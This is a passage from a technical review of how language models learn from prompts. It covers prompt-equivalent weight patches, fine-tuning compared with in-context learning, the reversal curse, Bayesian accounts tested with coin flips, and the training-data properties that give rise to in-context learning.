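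(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

In other words, ΔW has to turn a into W(a′ − a). Many matrices do this, and the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

where |a|² is the dot product of a with itself. When this matrix multiplies a, the factor aᵀa cancels |a|² and leaves W(a′ − a), as required. The formula works for any a except zero.

Suppose that W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), that a is (1, 1), and that the context changes it to a′ = (2, 0). The change is (1, −1), which W turns into (2, −1). Multiplying this column by aᵀ/2 = (0.5, 0.5) gives a patch with the rows (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5). The original matrix with the context and the patched matrix without it then give the same result:

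Wa′ = (2×2, 1×0) = (4, 0)

(W + ΔW)a = (3×1 + 1×1, −0.5×1 + 0.5×1) = (4, 0)

In a real transformer, the output of attention also goes into the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding a′ − a to the layer's output, much as other researchers add a function vector. Each layer gets its own patch and added vector. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the patched and prompted computations differed by about a millionth.

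### A new patch for every token

The patch in the example is right only for the vector a. Suppose a second test input has the vector b = (1, −1), and the same context shifts it by the same amount, to (2, −2). The correct product is then (4, −2). But the patch for a adds nothing to the product for b, since 1 − 1 = 0 and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the patched matrix gives (2, −1), which is what the model would compute with no context. For b, the formula gives a different patch, with rows (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5).

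To generate text this way, a program has to compute new patches for every token. It must first run the model with the full prompt to get a′, which the formula uses, so the patches save no computation.

Dherin and colleagues put the added vector in a bias term, which many current models lack. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, solved this for Google's Gemma models by patching both input matrices of the MLP and the scaling vector that follows it. They asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At each token, they patched the model to replace the prompt and everything written so far, then compared the patched model's next token with the prompted model's.

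Every token matched with 32-bit numbers, but 87.5% matched with less precise 16-bit numbers, because the formula divides by some very small values. A more stable version of the formula brought this back to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the prompt and on another model, Falcon. The general theorem covers Llama, Mistral, Qwen and mixtures of experts. Innocenti and Achour independently extended the original formula to every token position in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), but they checked it only on toy regression.

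### One patch for many inputs

A reusable patch would have to work for inputs that weren't used to compute it. In the example, adding the two patches gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (−1, 0), which is right for both a and b. But a third input, (0, 1), might need the same shift, and the combined patch doesn't shift it at all. No single matrix works for all three. Adding the fixed vector (2, −1) to the product would work for all three, but only because this context shifts every input by the same amount, which real contexts generally don't.

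The natural compromise is the matrix that comes closest on average over a set of sample inputs. Dherin and colleagues call this a thought patch and tried it on a one-layer transformer trained on regression. With 100 sample inputs, it worked nearly as well on new inputs as on the samples. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, then applied the idea to Gemma 3 1B. In each layer, they averaged the shifts to get a fixed vector and chose the matrix M that minimises

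sum over the samples of |Maᵢ − W(a′ᵢ − aᵢ)|²

Most of their patches needed only five or ten samples:

| Task | With the instruction or data in the prompt (%) | With the patch only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three single digits | 100 | 100 |
| French words into English (closeness in meaning) | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up an entry in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |
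| The same, with the question worded differently | not reported | 42.7 |

A patch also made the model rewrite offensive comments politely. The share of comments rated toxic fell from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as with the instruction in the prompt, though the rewritten comments kept less of the original meaning. The dictionary results show a more serious weakness, because accuracy fell by more than half when the wording of the questions changed. The patch seems to have tied the entries to particular forms of question.

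In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested a simpler fixed patch based on the formula. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and doubling a number. The model averaged 89.3% with 16 demonstrations in the prompt, but only 12.8% with the patch and no demonstrations, mostly from capitals. When they used gradient descent to find a change of the same mathematical form, a single column times a single row, the model reached 88.2%. A small fixed change can therefore nearly match the demonstrations on these tasks, but the formula did not produce it. They tuned only the patch's layer and size and did not test the fitted version of Mazzawi and colleagues, so a better implementation might score higher.

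In the main experiment, Skianis and Likas gave the small model's weights and the 16 demonstrations to frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and asked them to edit the weights without gradient descent. The finished edits averaged at least 88.5% accuracy, partly because the editors could already do the tasks and add their own examples. In most of the runs that the researchers annotated, the editor's main strategy was to write the shift caused by the demonstrations into the weights. But accuracy with Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13% on a question-and-answer layout that the editor had not seen, while prompting still gave 89%.

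Other systems train a second network to produce the patch. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes one that turns a context into a reusable weight change without separate fine-tuning. *Internalizer* (2026) points out that earlier networks of this kind each worked with only one base model, which had at most about 14 billion weights. *PatchKV* (2026) uses a fitted patch only to make up for information lost in compressing the KV cache.

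### What the formula explains

Like the ΔW of Dai and colleagues, an exact patch exists even in a network with random weights, and it exists for any prompt, including gibberish. Its existence therefore can't explain why demonstrations help. Attention has already put whatever is useful about the context into a′, which is an input to the formula. Explaining why a′ leads to a good answer still requires studying the attention heads that produced it.

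The patch also doesn't show where in the network the model uses the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many patches give the same output, and in theory a patch to the last layer alone could account for the whole context's effect. They chose small changes spread over all the layers. They also say the equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs any such algorithm.

Dherin and colleagues also write the patches as gradient descent, with one step for each token of context. They acknowledge that this form is an "algebraic consequence" of adding up changes. For example, suppose a single weight goes from 2 to 5 and then to 1. With a step size of 1, the first change is a step of gradient descent on the loss −3w, whose slope is −3, and the second is a step on the loss 4w. Any sequence of numbers can be described this way if one chooses each loss after seeing the change. Ordinary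 gradient descent instead uses a loss that is chosen beforehand and measures errors on the task.

They reply that the steps do track a real task in practice. They took a transformer trained to learn linear functions from examples and computed its patches as the examples arrived. Separately, they fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. Both procedures lowered the error on a new input in much the same way, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is good evidence for that network, but the comparison did not include a language model, and von Oswald and colleagues had already found behaviour like gradient descent in transformers trained on regression.

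In another experiment, they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which reads the examples one at a time into a fixed-size state. The formula also gives exact patches for this network, but they changed erratically as more examples arrived, whereas the attention network's patches settled down. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this is why recurrent networks are worse at learning from context.

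The formula is more informative about model editing because it shows why adding a vector to the residual stream or slightly changing an MLP matrix can imitate a prompt. Researchers had found these effects mostly by trial and error.

### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

A more direct comparison gives a model the same text once in the prompt and once through fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for using models of different sizes and sometimes different data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by giving one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, invented facts that could not have been in its original training data.

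One of their data sets had 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the model a description and compared the probabilities of four names, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was almost always right when the data was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave higher probabilities to the names of other celebrities, which had sometimes come after the description in training.

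Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that it does not directly reward predicting A after B. A sentence in the prompt doesn't have this limitation. When the question repeats the description, attention can match it with the earlier description, whose vectors can include information about the name before it.

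The advantage of prompting was smaller in other tests. One data set had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to complete the reversed comparison with "less" or "more". The advantage may have been smaller partly because of the nonsense words, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made prompting much less accurate. Another set had 69 pairs of statements from which a third follows. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than guessing on this set, perhaps because some conclusions resemble the training sentences, but prompting did much better than fine-tuning.

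The largest test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuned models could reverse some of the facts in the articles, probably because related facts there also pointed to the answer. Prompting was better overall, even though Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents from their largest data sets in the prompt. It had almost no advantage when the articles gave only one fact about a category. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some questions, including those that required combining two statements.

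The weights can hold the missing conclusions if training includes them. Lampinen and colleagues put the training text in a model's prompt and had it generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these additions matched or beat prompting in many of the tests. The original text already implied the reversed facts, but fine-tuning on that text alone had not enabled the model to use them.

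Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what changes inside a model when training overcomes the reversal curse. Ordinary next-token training on facts in one direction gave close to 0% on the reverse. They then tried two kinds of training with gaps. A model of the BERT type, which has no causal mask, filled in missing words from both sides. An ordinary language model read a sentence with gaps and then had to predict the complete sentence. As a check, they repeated both without ever hiding the first item in the fact, such as the celebrity's name:

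| Facts | BERT type (% of reversals correct) | Language model with gaps (% correct) | Either, first item never hidden (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations, trained from scratch | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The models learned to recall the name only if training sometimes required them to predict it from the rest of the sentence. Even then, they seemed to store the two directions separately. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in the language model a simple classifier could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for linear connections, so a nonlinear one may exist.

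These results suggest that prompting a model with a text is not equivalent to fine-tuning it on that text. Ordinary fine-tuning strengthens the predictions it trains, while a prompt keeps the statement available for whatever question comes next. The exact patches reproduce this flexibility only because a program computes a new patch for each question.

### When each works better

In October 2026, Chlon and Huang, in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), proposed a common measure for data in the prompt and data in the weights. They count how many bits the data save when the model predicts a new answer, where one bit is a factor of two in probability. On average,

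bits saved = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the gain from learning what answers are likely in general, and decoding loss is what the model loses by using the stored information imperfectly.

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, "foo" and "bar", and without any context a model gives each a probability of 1/8. Its log loss on the right label is then 3 bits. A context that only shows which labels are possible raises both probabilities to 1/2 and lowers the loss to 1 bit, and this 2-bit reduction is the prior repair. Demonstrations that settle which label is right can remove the remaining bit. If the model still gives the right label a probability of 0.8 instead of 1, a loss of 0.32 bits remains, so the total reduction is 2 + 1 − 0.32 = 2.68 bits. Chlon and Huang use prior repair to explain why demonstrations with random labels still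 help.

Like the patch formula, this equation holds for any model, so its value depends on what it rules out. If all the data fit in the context window, the prompt keeps all the information, and fine-tuning can beat prompting by at most the decoding loss. If only some of the data fit, prompting can't use the rest, but fine-tuning can continue to improve.

Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer trained to learn linear functions from examples. When the examples fitted in its context window, using them as context beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits on a block of 16 new examples, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse. Fine-tuning did better once there were at least 128 examples to learn from with a window of 8 examples, or 256 with a window of 16. The network had been trained specifically to learn from its context, which favours prompting as long as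 the data fit.

GPT-2 gave the opposite result. Four passages of Shakespeare fit in its context window, but fine-tuning on them improved its predictions of other passages by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than putting them in the prompt did. Fine-tuning thus gave the right token about 1.3 to 1.5 times the probability that prompting did. The prompt contained the same text, so GPT-2 must have used it poorly. The gap might be smaller for a stronger model. In an exploratory test with invented rules for rewriting formulas, Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting generally did better with few examples but gained little from more, while fine-tuning improved steadily as examples were added.

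The theory also gives a minimum size for a reusable patch. To replace a dictionary with 32 entries, each with one of 16 equally likely values, a patch must store at least 32 × 4 = 128 bits. Mazzawi and colleagues computed patches that can store far more, so lack of space can't be why those patches failed on reworded questions. The researchers suspect that the fitting procedure adapted too closely to the questions it was given.

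## Does the model treat a prompt as evidence about the task?

The Bayesian account describes what a network predicts, whereas attention heads, inner regressions and weight patches are ideas about how it processes a prompt. A training text rarely states what kind of text it is, so a model that predicts both recipes and court judgments well has to use the words so far to tell them apart. If it does the same with a prompt, demonstrations and instructions serve as evidence about an unstated task, topic or author, which researchers call a latent concept.

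### Averaging over possible tasks

On this account, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts c of p(output | prompt, c) × p(c | prompt)

The weight of each concept is its posterior, the probability of the concept given the prompt. It follows from Bayes' rule:

p(c | prompt) = p(prompt | c) × p(c) / p(prompt)

Here p(c) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in training, and p(prompt | c) is the likelihood, which measures how well the concept explains the prompt. If training documents come from a mixture of concepts, this average is the correct probability of the next token and so gives the lowest average loss. Training therefore pushes a model towards the Bayesian prediction without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. How close the model gets depends partly on how varied its training tasks are.

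With only two concepts, odds make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that the odds of a reversed labelling against the ordinary one start at 1 to 99, and that each demonstration is three times likelier under the reversed labelling. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds by three:

| Demonstrations | Odds of reversed labelling | Log odds (nats) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 1% |
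| 2 | 9 to 99 | −2.4 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | −1.3 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 99 | 4.2 | 99% |

Every demonstration adds the same 1.1 nats to the log odds, but the first two together raise the probability by only 7 points, while the fifth raises it by 26. Steadily accumulating evidence can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour.

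The same arithmetic fits the small effect of random labels, since equal numbers of reversed and ordinary labels would cancel out and leave the odds at 1 to 99. A low prior would also explain why a model needs more examples to learn flipped labels than invented ones. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues found with flipped labels fits less well, because odds that triple with every example would eventually outweigh any prior above zero.

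### A training text with hidden concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, stated the idea as a theorem. One of their example prompts contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Short biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognises the pattern can supply "Polish". But in an ordinary biography, "German" would be followed by something like "physicist", not another person's name, so each join between examples looks unnatural even under the right concept.

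The theorem assumes that training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random through a series of unobserved states, such as "name" and "nationality", and produces a token from each. The concept determines how likely each move is. Xie and colleagues proved that, for a language model that has learned this mixture perfectly, the most probable answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that

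information in each example about the concept > error from the joins

The left side measures how much better the right concept predicts the tokens of an example than a rival concept does, and the condition has to hold for every rival. The proof also requires that:

- the right concept occurs in the training mixture;
- the separator between examples does not strongly favour one concept;
- examples begin much as text after a separator normally would;
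- the right concept does not make any part of the prompt impossible.

Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they contain more information without adding joins between examples. The inputs, as well as the labels, are therefore evidence about the task.

To test the theory, the researchers generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, both learned from examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Transformers trained on text from a single concept, or on random transitions between tokens, did not learn from examples. The transformer therefore needed a set of concepts to tell apart, not just varied training text. The set-up also reproduced some oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and in some settings accuracy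 was lower with a few examples than with none.

However, the transformer failed on prompts from five new concepts. Real language models can learn some distinctions that cannot have been in their training data, such as which of two people wrote a private message. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by recombining familiar parts. Allowing for recombination would make the account more realistic but harder to test, because with enough combinations almost any successful prompt would match some concept.

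### Roles and styles

A latent concept can also be a type of author. Text that opens with "As a pharmacist, I am often asked" usually continues with a pharmacist's vocabulary and concerns, so the opening helps predict the rest. On the Bayesian account, the prompt "You are an experienced pharmacist" works the same way, and one such sentence can provide as much evidence as many demonstrations. Suppose that one writer in 1,000 is a pharmacist and that such a sentence is 2,000 times as likely before a pharmacist's text as before anyone else's. The sentence then raises the odds that the writer is a pharmacist from 1:999 to 2,000:999, a probability of 67%. Style is also evidence, so a question set out like an exam paper makes an exam-style answer more likely, even without any mention of an exam.

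A plain description can be weak evidence, though. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told models what percentage of the time a coin lands on heads. Base models generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the coin always or never landed on heads. A role prompt may therefore work in a chat model partly because developers trained the model to follow such instructions. We can't tell from the prompt's effect alone how much comes from that training and how much from the model's inferences about the author.

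### Sudden switches and steering

Some models switch suddenly. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a short pattern of heads and tails repeated many times and asked whether a random process had produced it. As the sequence grew, the answer changed sharply from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". When asked to continue such a sequence, the model went from producing random-looking flips to repeating the pattern. The researchers expected averaging to produce gradual change, so they took this as a sign that the model selects a single concept. But averaging can also produce a steep curve, as the table of odds shows, so a sharp change alone doesn't show whether the model is selecting or averaging.

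Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula based on averaging to curves of this kind, mainly from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used five sets of questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Each prompt contained up to 128 answers typical of someone with a particular personality trait or outlook, and they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. The matching answer was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest, so always answering "Yes" would have matched the character only half the time.

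They also steered the model by adding a vector to its residual stream, much as other researchers had added function vectors. To get this vector, they subtracted the average activations for one kind of response from those for the opposite kind. Their formula combines both influences:

log odds of the concept = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the prior log odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of steering. The constants γ and a scale the effects of examples and steering. The exponent makes each additional example add less evidence than the one before. With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence. Strict Bayesian updating on independent examples would require α = 0, but earlier measurements on language models had shown this kind of slowing.

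Steering adds the same amount to the log odds regardless of the number of demonstrations, so the researchers describe it as a change of prior. In the example with reversed labels, steering that added 2.2 nats would raise the prior odds from 1:99 to 1:11. The probability would then reach 45% after two demonstrations instead of four, and 71% after three instead of five.

The fitted formula predicted the model's average probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five sets. It also worked on a task where the researchers had reassigned the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news, so that the model had to learn new meanings for them. The steering vector pointed from the ordinary labelling to the new one. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed considerably more examples to switch than it had on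 the personality questions. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few examples to take on a personality, and the formula fitted its behaviour as well as the smaller model's.

These correlations are less decisive than they look, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and the held-out points came from the same tasks. The fit mainly shows that examples and steering add up in log odds. It also uses averages over 100 random prompts per condition. If every prompt caused an abrupt switch, but at a different number of examples, the average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve. The formula stops working when steering is very strong, because the answers then drift towards 50%.

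### Coin flips

Coin flips allow a stricter test, because Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, then after k heads in n flips

p(next flip is heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 7 heads in 10 flips, this is 8/12, or 0.67.

Gupta and colleagues found that all their models favoured heads when the prompt contained no flips. Just three flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, but even 100 were not enough to match it fully. They then gave the models 50 flips from a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 from one that landed on heads 25% of the time. The formula above gives every flip equal weight, but the models gave more weight to recent flips. A rule that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip fitted their predictions better.

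The best value of γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Under this rule, all past flips together never count for more than 1/(1 − γ) flips, which is about eight for the base model and two for the tuned one. The discount is therefore larger than the "slight" one the paper describes. A Bayesian learner that expected the coin to change would also discount old flips, so favouring recent evidence is not a mistake in itself. But the best values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models, which would imply very different assumptions about the same coin.

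Smaller and larger models tend to depart from the Bayesian answer in opposite directions. In *BayesBench* (2026), models received 100 coin flips one at a time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones were often overconfident and moved too close to 0% or 100%.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test of consistency. On average, a Bayesian learner's prediction should not change when it adds flips that it has generated itself, because these contain no new information about the coin. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it generates heads with probability 2/3, which moves its next prediction to 9/13, and tails with probability 1/3, which moves it to 8/13. The average is unchanged:

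2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

Falck and colleagues gave several models 50 coin flips and let them generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on written records of symptoms and disease. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that long runs are a harsh test because small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would go wrong at least once in 63% of 100-step runs.

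### The cost of order

Order effects in language models rule out only the version of the Bayesian account in which examples are interchangeable. In the mixture that Xie and colleagues studied, each example affects the probability of the next, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor could change its answer when the examples are reordered.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, asked how much the order effects cost. They split the error of a prediction into two parts:

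average error for one order = error of the average over orders + cost of using one order

On sequences of 256 zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B differed only slightly from the Bayesian prediction, by 0.020 bits for a single order and 0.002 bits when the researchers averaged its predictions over many orders. Much of the effect of order came from the position signal. When the researchers restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, the predictions varied about 21 times less between orders but became slightly less accurate.

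However, averaging over orders can make very crude methods look Bayesian. For example, after 7 heads and 3 tails, a program that always predicts a repeat of the last flip would give heads a probability of either 100% or 0%, depending on which came last. Its average over all orders would be 70%, close to the Bayesian 67%, even though it ignores nine of the ten flips. The error on single orders is therefore more important, and Qwen's was far lower than such a program's would be.

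### Asking for the probabilities directly

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models can calculate a posterior when asked for one. In one task, a model had to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. The prompt gave the prior probabilities, the rules linking each class to experimental results, and the results so far. Another task was a game of Twenty Questions about animals, in which the researchers checked the model's probabilities against those implied by its own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal.

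All five open models violated Bayes' rule in both tasks when reasoning was switched off. They gave the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player would. The three models that supported reasoning improved greatly when it was on, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player on the simpler version of the protein task. On the harder version, which has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right answer only when it could run code.

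These results are weak evidence about whether a model weighs demonstrations implicitly. Most people couldn't calculate a posterior over eight proteins in their heads, but they can tell a recipe from a court judgment after a few words. Conversely, if a model applies Bayes' rule in written steps, that is no evidence that it uses the rule in a single forward pass.

### Inferring a structure or copying transitions

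In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish inference from copying in Llama 3.1 8B. They arranged 16 unrelated nouns in either a four-by-four grid or a ring, and wrote prompts in which each word was followed by a randomly chosen neighbour. A model can predict the next word by copying what followed the current word earlier in the prompt, as induction heads do, or by inferring the whole arrangement. Earlier work had found that the model's vectors for the words come to mirror the grid, and Arditi had replied in a blog post that induction heads could explain this.

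When the researchers mixed equal amounts of both walks in one prompt, the model's vectors showed the grid along some directions and the ring along others. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two. They also inserted the last-position vector from a prompt with one arrangement into a prompt with the other. In the late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the first arrangement, even for pairs of neighbours that had never occurred together in the receiving prompt. Adding the average difference between the two arrangements' vectors recovered about 45% of the preference, while adding random vectors had almost no effect.

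Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate at the same time. The separate directions are their best evidence. The transfer is weaker evidence because the inserted vector came from a prompt where those neighbours could have occurred together, so induction heads might already have written the prediction into it. The model also seemed to adopt the grid less readily, which the researchers attribute to the grid's greater complexity. But they compared only two arrangements, so any other difference between them could be the cause.

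### Bayesian predictions without a posterior

Belief and circuitry are partly compatible explanations, because simple operations can give the Bayesian answer. The formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) comes from averaging over every possible bias of the coin, but a network needs only two counts to compute it: the number of flips (n) and the number of times one outcome occurred (k). Chlon and colleagues found that a linear probe could read both counts almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's vectors. When they transferred a small part of the vector related to these counts from one prompt to another, the second prompt's prediction moved 88% of the way to the first's. Qwen therefore seems to use a count, which is enough to produce the right probability without representing all the possible biases.

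Labels may work similarly. In log form, Bayes' rule adds the evidence from each example to a prior, and attention heads also add their outputs to the residual stream. Heads that look up labels could therefore imitate the rule if each matching example raised the right logit by a suitable amount. Evidence would then accumulate more slowly because of limits on how much attention the examples can receive, and the order of examples would matter if the heads attended more to recent positions.

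To show that a network does more than this, researchers would have to find a representation of the competing possibilities and show that the network uses it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2 9B (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, 2026). In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. The unmodified model's recommendations matched the ideal Bayesian ones about a third of the time, no better than chance, and probes found almost no information about the user's likely preferences in its vectors.

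After fine-tuning on a Bayesian program's recommendations, the model agreed with the ideal 84% of the time, compared with 69% after fine-tuning on the users' true choices. Probes could now recover probabilities for the user's preferences from the middle layers, and changing the vectors there partly changed the recommendations. A transformer can therefore learn to represent something like a posterior and act on it, but ordinary training had not produced such a representation for this task.

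## What in training produces the ability to learn from a prompt?

Training indirectly rewards learning from examples, even though the loss formula has no term for it, because documents contain repeated patterns. A court report uses the same names throughout, a table has the same kind of entry in every row, and a series of exam questions keeps one layout. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few items predicts the rest better, which lowers its loss.

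Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, make this precise. The loss on a document is a sum over its pieces:

total loss = −ln p(d₁) − ln p(d₂ | d₁) − ln p(d₃ | d₁, d₂) − …

This total is the area under a graph of the loss at each position, so a model that learns faster from the early part has a lower total. Suppose each of a table's 20 rows ends in one of 16 equally likely codes, determined by an invented rule. A model that ignores the earlier rows has a loss of ln 16 = 2.77 nats on each row, or 55.5 in total. A model that works out the rule after three rows, and then gives the right code a probability of 0.9, has a total loss of 3 × 2.77 + 17 × 0.11 = 10.1 nats.

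In ordinary text, a model can often lower its loss by using earlier parts of a passage to predict what comes next. In the training text for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), 31.7% of the tokens completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same passage. But a model can also lower its loss by memorising facts and tasks in its weights, so the training objective alone doesn't guarantee that it will learn from context.

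### Removing patterns from real text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, tested the idea by damaging the patterns. They looked for parallel structures, pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. In one medical text, "mortality rates again in 2015" comes some way before "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs automatically, they trained GPT-2 for one step on the last token of an earlier phrase and measured how much this improved its prediction of a later one:

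strength = ln p(end of later phrase) after the step − ln p(end of later phrase) before it

The researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random one, then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing verb tenses and copying, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. The margin by which accuracy exceeded guessing fell by an average of 51.1%, compared with 1.5% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. In the largest model, this margin fell from 38.7 points to 24.0.

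After fine-tuning on 128 examples, the models did about as well as the models with random replacements, so they had not lost the skills themselves. Damaging only the other parallel structures, while leaving all repeated phrases intact, still reduced accuracy by 37.9% and even reduced the score for copying by 81.8%, so literal repetition was not the whole explanation.

However, random tokens also teach the model that patterns break off just where they would normally continue. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-2 can unlearn the ability from such text, but weaker evidence about what a new model needs to acquire it. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test this by training models from scratch.

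### Bursts and rare items

Researchers can fully control the training data of a small network. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence contained eight labelled drawings, then one for the network to label. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. To test learning from context, the researchers took two characters that had not appeared in training, randomly labelled them 0 and 1, and gave four drawings of each before the one to label.

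Three properties of the training data made the network better at this test and usually worse at recalling memorised labels:

- **Bursts.** In a bursty sequence, the character to label had already appeared three times. The more sequences were bursty, the better the network learned from context.
- **Many rare classes.** Performance improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800 (with rotated and mirrored copies), when each one came up less often.
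- **Changing meanings.** It helped to give a character several possible labels, with one used consistently within each sequence. Using varied drawings of each character also helped, apparently because it hindered memorising more than learning from context.

A language model needs both abilities, and a skewed distribution allowed the small network to have both. In these experiments, the frequency of a character was proportional to

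1 / rank^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the network learned from context but memorised nothing. With α = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and the network memorised the ten most common characters while still learning new ones from context. With a stronger skew, it mostly memorised. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best value may depend on the training set-up. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that such long-tailed data helps a model pick the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise worse, especially when it has little data.

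### How many tasks a network needs

The number of different tasks in training matters too. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear functions of eight numbers, with up to 16 noisy examples in a prompt. The training functions all came from a fixed set chosen beforehand, and the researchers then tested the transformers on new functions.

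A network that has memorised its training functions can predict with a weighted average of them, in which the weight of each function is proportional to

exp(−sum of its squared errors / 2σ²)

where σ² measures the noise. Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, with σ² = 0.25, and suppose that training contained only the slopes 1 and 4. Their squared errors add up to 5 and 20, so almost all the weight goes to slope 1, and the prediction for 3 is 3. Ridge regression is not limited to remembered slopes. With λ = 0.25, it gives a slope of 10/5.25 = 1.90 and a prediction of 5.71, much closer to the right answer of 6.

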